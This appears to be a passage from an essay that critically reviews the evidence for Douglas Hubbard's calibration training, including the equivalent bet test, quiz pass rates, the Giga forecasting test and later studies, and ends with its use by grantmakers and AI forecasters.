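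In another of their experiments, 93 people gave 80% ranges for quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles, then chose between betting on their range and playing a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. In most cases they preferred their own range, although that bet won only 69% of the time. This is the most awkward result for Hubbard, because under his rule these choices would have counted as underconfident and people would have had to narrow ranges that were already too narrow.

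Hubbard's 80% and this result may both be right. Few of his trainees can have felt they knew much about the speed of steam locomotives in 1938, while many students at a Californian university have some idea of the drive to Los Angeles. Hubbard is probably also right that most people who choose the dial are overconfident, because the first ranges people give in his quizzes contain the answer only about half the time. Without those quiz results, the preference for the dial would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

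For a manager estimating things in her own field, the greater danger is that she will stop widening her range too early. Heath and Tversky recruited 23 students who rated themselves as knowing a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. The students predicted 20 election results and 20 games, then ranked bets with the same stated probability of winning. They tended to rank bets on their strong subject first, chance second and their weak subject last. Yet they were most overconfident about their strong subject, where bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the weak subject and 69% for chance.

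### Can quiz feedback correct the test?

The best defense of Hubbard is that nobody in his workshops uses the test alone. If a trainee dislikes unknown odds and widens her ranges too far, nearly all of them will contain the answer, and she can learn to stop widening sooner. If she likes betting on her own answers too much, she will see too many misses and can learn to keep widening after the two bets feel equal. This can work even if the test is biased, as long as the bias is steady enough for her to learn to correct it.

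It takes more than one quiz to learn your own bias. Someone whose ranges each have a 97% chance of containing the answer will get a perfect score on twenty questions about 54% of the time, but a calibrated person, whose ranges each have a 90% chance, will also get one about 12% of the time. A harder problem is that the bias may not be steady. If Heath and Tversky are right, a manager may favour the dial on trivia and her own range at work. Correcting for the bias she saw in the quizzes would then make her work estimates worse, and only feedback on those estimates could fix that.

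The online course advises trainees to start with extremely wide ranges. According to Kelly and Mandel, trainees then prefer to bet on the range, so they narrow it. This should help anyone who can't tell exactly when they are indifferent between the two bets. If a trainee can't tell an 80% chance from a 95% chance, she will stop near 80% when she widens a narrow range and near 95% when she narrows a wide one. Starting wide makes her less overconfident but no better at telling those chances apart.

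### Pretend bets and real ones

Hubbard writes that even pretending to bet money significantly improves people's ability to assess odds, and that actually betting is only slightly better. For the first claim he cites a well-known review of calibration research but names no experiment. In an earlier version of that review, *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips found little research on how well training could overcome poor calibration. Hubbard cites the version that covers work up to 1980, whose summary Daily Speculations reprints in *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023). In that version, the reviewers concluded that training improves calibration "only to a limited extent". Neither summary mentions betting, so neither supports the claim that a pretend bet makes a significant difference.

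Putting money on an answer doesn't guarantee good calibration. In 1977 Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments in which people were wrong too often about answers they were almost certain of, but were still willing to stake money on their stated odds.

Heath and Tversky's experiment with multiple-choice questions gives some support to Hubbard's second claim, that real money adds little. They paid 26 of the students according to how their bets turned out, while the other 29 took part for course credit. The paid students were 60% confident on average and got 47% right. The unpaid students were 53% confident and got 43% right, so the paid group was, if anything, slightly more overconfident. The comparison is rough because the paid students came from economics classes and the unpaid ones from psychology. Both groups stated their confidence before choosing their bets, so the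 experiment can't show whether thinking about a bet would have improved their calibration.

Hubbard also supports the test with evidence from readers and clients who ran their own workshops. Whenever they calibrated fewer people than he did, he found that they had left out some of his techniques, in particular the equivalent bet. He concludes that it seems to be one of the most important techniques. But workshops that skipped the bet may have skipped other things too, or had less experienced trainers. Kelly and Mandel's study can't isolate the bet's effect either, because all the analysts in it took the whole course.

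The test might also work simply because the trainer suggests how people should change their answers, for example by saying that most people choose the dial and need wider ranges. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, point out that few methods of reducing overconfidence have succeeded, and that those few may only have made such suggestions. To measure the effect of the bet itself, an experimenter could tell two randomly chosen groups that most people's ranges are too narrow, teach the test to only one of them, and compare their hit rates on the next quiz.

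## What the evidence shows about the training

Hubbard has recorded his trainees' quiz scores since 1995 and has used much the same methods since 2001. According to Hubbard (2010), more than 200 people had gone through the half-day workshop by 2009. After the fifth quiz, 75% of them were calibrated on the range questions. Another 10% had improved significantly but were still not calibrated, and 15% had not improved significantly.

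Hubbard's later figures are a little better. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a book Hubbard wrote with Richard Seiersen, which gives well over 1,000 trainees and a split of 80%, 10% and 10%. In a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Measuring everything that matters*, Hubbard put the total at over 2,000 and perhaps close to 3,000. He said that about 80% of them finish "statistically indistinguishable from a bookie" at putting odds on things.

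Hubbard's 75% counts trainees whose scores a calibrated person could plausibly have got. On a 20-question quiz, many uncalibrated people could have got those scores too. Trainees had up to four such quizzes, needed to do well on only one, and could stop once they did, so the 75% is a running total of everyone who had passed.

Hubbard's chapter on calibration doesn't give the pass mark. Suppose it was 17, the bottom of the range that his online course calls typical of calibrated people. A trainee whose ranges each have a fixed chance of containing the answer would then pass this often:

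| True hit rate | Passes a given quiz | Passes at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 75% | 23% | 64% |
| 80% | 41% | 88% |
| 90% | 87% | over 99.9% |

In the 75% row, the chance of failing one quiz is about 0.775, so the chance of failing all four is 0.775⁴, or about 36%, and the chance of passing at least one is about 64%. If every trainee reached a true hit rate of 78% by the second quiz and then stopped improving, about 80% of them would pass, and none would be calibrated. But luck alone can't explain the pass rate. Typical beginners, shown in the top row, have a hit rate of about 53% and would almost never pass, so most trainees must have improved a lot.

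Hubbard's group averages fit this reading. They rise over the first two or three quizzes, then level off short of 90%. He says most people do superbly, but a few poor performers pull the average down. That may be right, but the average could also level off because the best people leave early, if it covers only those still taking quizzes. Hubbard would have to give everyone all five quizzes to find out whether most trainees reach 90% or stall around 80%.

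Hubbard regards the 15% who didn't improve as unimportant, because everyone whose estimates he relied on for a real decision was in one of the other groups. Some of the 15% may also have improved without his noticing, because a rise from 5 out of 10 on the first quiz to 14 out of 20 on a later one could easily be due to chance.

### The Giga forecasts

Calibration on trivia is useful to a firm only if it carries over to what the firm has to estimate. Hubbard is certain that it does, and his main evidence is a test from 1997. Giga Information Group, which sold research on the IT industry, had started to attach odds to its predictions and asked him to train its analysts. At the end of the training, in January, 16 analysts judged 20 statements about what would happen by 1 June, such as that Intel would release its 300 MHz Pentium, and gave their confidence in each answer. Sixteen chief information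 officers from Giga's client firms, who had no training, judged the same statements.

The clients were badly overconfident. They were 90% confident in 58 answers but got less than 60% of them right, and they were certain of 21 but got only 67% right. The analysts' confidence was close to their results, though they were slightly overconfident when they were most sure. When they were 50% confident, they were right about 65% of the time. The analysts didn't get more answers right than the clients, but they expressed high confidence less often.

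Hubbard concludes that the training caused the entire difference. The comparison can't establish that, because nobody assigned people to the groups at random. The analysts worked for a firm that published odds, so, unlike the clients, they had a professional reason to be careful with odds. Hubbard did find that before the training the analysts had been as overconfident about trivia as the clients were about the forecasts. But he didn't have the analysts forecast anything before the training, so nobody knows how overconfident they would have been about their own industry.

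The test was also smaller than the number of answers suggests, because it covered only 20 events. One surprise from Intel could make many people wrong at once, so the 58 answers at 90% are much weaker evidence than forecasts of 58 separate events would be. This weakens the claim that the analysts were well calibrated, since they might have done worse on another 20 events. It matters less for the comparison between the groups, because both faced the same surprises.

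### Tests by other researchers

Goldenson and Stoddard tested similar training at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, using trivia questions from Hubbard's collection (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, 2013). Fourteen people, mostly graduate students, took four quizzes of 20 questions each. Their median hit rate rose from 40% on the first quiz to 80% on the last.

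They achieved this partly by giving wider ranges. The typical width rose from 50% of the true value to 83%, although with so few people this increase could be due to chance. The midpoints of the ranges also got closer to the truth, with the typical error falling from 46% to 24%. Calibration training doesn't teach the facts that the quizzes ask about, so the last quiz may have been easier. The typical error was highest on the third quiz, at 51%, which also suggests that the quizzes weren't equally hard. Some of the improvement in hit rates may therefore not have come from the training.

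The researchers also gave 29 people three quizzes about software projects, asking for example how many lines of code a program had. The median hit rate rose from 10% to 70%. But from the second quiz on, people had more background on each project and a table of similar projects to compare it with, which may have helped them more than the practice did.

Seven people took the trivia training the day before the software quizzes, and Goldenson and Stoddard compared them with seven who hadn't. The trivia-trained group gave wider ranges and had higher hit rates on all three software quizzes, but the difference in hit rates was statistically significant only on the second. Their midpoints were not significantly better. This is some evidence that caution learned on trivia carries over to professional questions, but the groups were very small and people weren't randomly assigned to them. One trivia-trained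 participant admitted going "back to my bad habits" on the first software quiz before widening the ranges on the other two.

Kelly and Mandel ran a larger study of Hubbard's online course at the request of a Canadian intelligence organisation that had already used it. Seventy intelligence analysts took one test about a week before the course and another a couple of days after. Each test had 20 range questions on the populations of cities and 20 true/false questions on which of two cities was larger. The course used general trivia, so the tests also measured whether the skill carried over to a new subject.

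The averages and test statistics in the article imply that the analysts' hit rate rose from about 38% to about 74%. This is a large gain, though still well short of 90%, and it is close to the median of 80% that Goldenson and Stoddard found. Hubbard rightly complains that averages hide how individuals did, and the differences here were big. After the course, 20 of the 70 analysts had either all of their ranges right or none. Among 70 calibrated people, you would expect eight or nine perfect scores and no zeros. Some of the perfect scores, however, probably came from ranges that were too wide.

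On the true/false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. They got 80% right before the course and 76% after it, a drop that could be due to chance. Their average confidence fell further, from about 70% to about 62%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to about 14.

### Better self-knowledge or less confidence?

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly makes people less confident. This helps when they are overconfident, as they were about ranges, and harms them when they aren't. Someone who had learned to judge their own knowledge better would have become less confident on the ranges and more confident on the true/false questions. The course would have looked highly effective in a test of ranges alone and harmful in a test of true/false questions alone.

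They also note that the analysts who improved most on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. This supports their conclusion less than they suggest. If the course had simply made people more cautious, you would expect those who became much more cautious about ranges to do the same with true/false answers. With only 20 questions of each kind per test, individual changes are also too noisy to reveal much of a pattern.

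The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the result. People in Hubbard's workshops get only 62% of the true/false trivia right, and they learn from the feedback to be less confident. The analysts got 80% of the city questions right before the course, so applying a lesson learned on harder questions would have made them too unsure of their answers. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty in both the training and the test to see whether trainees adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Intelligence analysts may also be unusual, since Mandel had earlier found that Canadian analysts' forecasts were underconfident.

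The study had no control group of analysts who took both tests without the course. The researchers matched the two sets of questions for difficulty and familiarity, and taking a second test probably would not nearly double the hit rate on its own. It could more easily explain a change of four or five points, so the harm to true/false answers is less certain than the benefit to ranges.

Still, the Giga results fit the idea that the training lowers confidence. The trained analysts got no more answers right than the clients, and they did better than they expected on the answers they rated 50%. In the Clearer Thinking interview, a few months before Kelly and Mandel's article came out, Hubbard himself said that arguing in favour of a range doesn't help much and that people need scepticism.

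### Feedback without Hubbard's other techniques

Repeated quizzes with feedback are the oldest part of the training. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on this method in 1980. In an account that Muehlhauser quotes, people answered 200 general knowledge questions per session and then discussed a summary of their performance with the experimenter. Everyone who began poorly calibrated improved substantially. They attended eleven sessions, but all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback.

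Overconfident ranges were harder to correct in another early study, by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa. They asked Harvard MBA students for ranges that were 98% likely to contain the answer, so only 2% should have missed. The students' ranges missed 41% of the time before feedback and 23% after one round. As in Hubbard's averages, the improvement was large but stopped well short of calibration.

Some newer studies have tried to do without a trainer. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of the more challenging training in the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved the students' Brier scores. The study tests transfer better than most, because the training was generic and the forecasts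 were about real events. The researchers call the result only a proof of concept because the effect was small.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two much larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people, and found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned only whether each answer was right and what percentage they had got right in each block of questions. Another group also received a score for every answer and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident. The score came from a rule that Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, had designed to be easy for trainees to understand.

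This is the strongest evidence against relying on feedback alone, but it doesn't contradict the large gains on ranges, because Martin and Mandel tested only questions with two possible answers. Kelly and Mandel found no improvement on those either. People may find it easier to learn to make their ranges much wider than to learn when to say 60% instead of 70%.

Hubbard blames weaker results elsewhere partly on trainers who left out the equivalent bet test. That can't explain Kelly and Mandel's results, because their analysts took Hubbard's own course, which included the test. In Goldenson and Stoddard's study, only six people reported using equivalent bets on the software questions, while 17 said they had simply widened their ranges. Hit rates still rose sharply, though the added background on the projects may explain much of the increase.

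His other explanation is motivation. Dale Roenigk of the University of North Carolina gave the training to students, who improved significantly, but far fewer of them became calibrated than in Hubbard's workshops. Hubbard suggests that the students had little reason to try, whereas most of his managers knew they would soon have to make real estimates. This is plausible, and if it is right, his own pass rates are a poor guide to how well a class of students or a casual user of an app would do. Motivation explains the intelligence analysts' results less well, because they make probability judgements for a living, although they took the course voluntarily and without pay.

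### From trivia to grants and AI forecasts

People who make forecasts about AI have also taken the training. Luke Muehlhauser was in charge of improving forecasting at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, when he attended a short version of Hubbard's training online. The two other participants were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last. Muehlhauser found this "somewhat inspiring to watch", because such a useful skill can rarely be taught so quickly. Two people's scores on one set of questions are weak evidence, for the same reason that Hubbard's pass rates are hard to interpret.

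He hadn't seen the details of the Giga test, however, and he noted that it wasn't randomised. He also warned that a good forecaster needs resolution as well as calibration. He thought it plausible that calibration training mainly improves calibration, while knowledge of the subject improves resolution.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless paid developers to build a calibration app for its staff and the public. People on LessWrong and at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, also read the book. A CFAR staff member wrote in a comment on *How to calibrate your confidence intervals* that several colleagues had read at least part of the book or his notes on it.

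Whether practice on trivia helps with such forecasts is still disputed. Much of the evidence for calibration training comes from people who practised and were tested on the same kind of question. Muehlhauser gives the example of geologists at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, who used to give a 40% chance of oil to sites that produced it less than 20% of the time. They reportedly became well calibrated after estimating the chances for old sites and then learning the results. Because they practised on oil sites, their success is weak evidence that practice on trivia would help.

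One LessWrong user's experience suggests that calibration may need some adjustment in each new area. During the practice described in *Takeaways from calibration training*, Olli's calibration apparently got worse for a while after the category of question changed.

Other kinds of training can also improve real forecasts. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course of less than an hour during a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It taught forecasters to reason about probabilities, for instance by starting from how often similar events had happened. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than a control group's. This is better evidence than the Giga test that a short course can improve forecasts of world events, but the course was not Hubbard's.

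Open Philanthropy's staff also practise on their own work. Prieto explains that they often attach probabilities to the results of a grant, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year, and later check whether they were right. This avoids the problem of transfer for forecasts that can be checked soon. It helps little with longer-range forecasts, such as one Muehlhauser mentions in connection with the risks of advanced AI, which gave a particular type of technology a 10% chance of being developed within 20 years. Staff would have to wait until the 2030s to check it, and a single result couldn't show whether 10% had been the right number.
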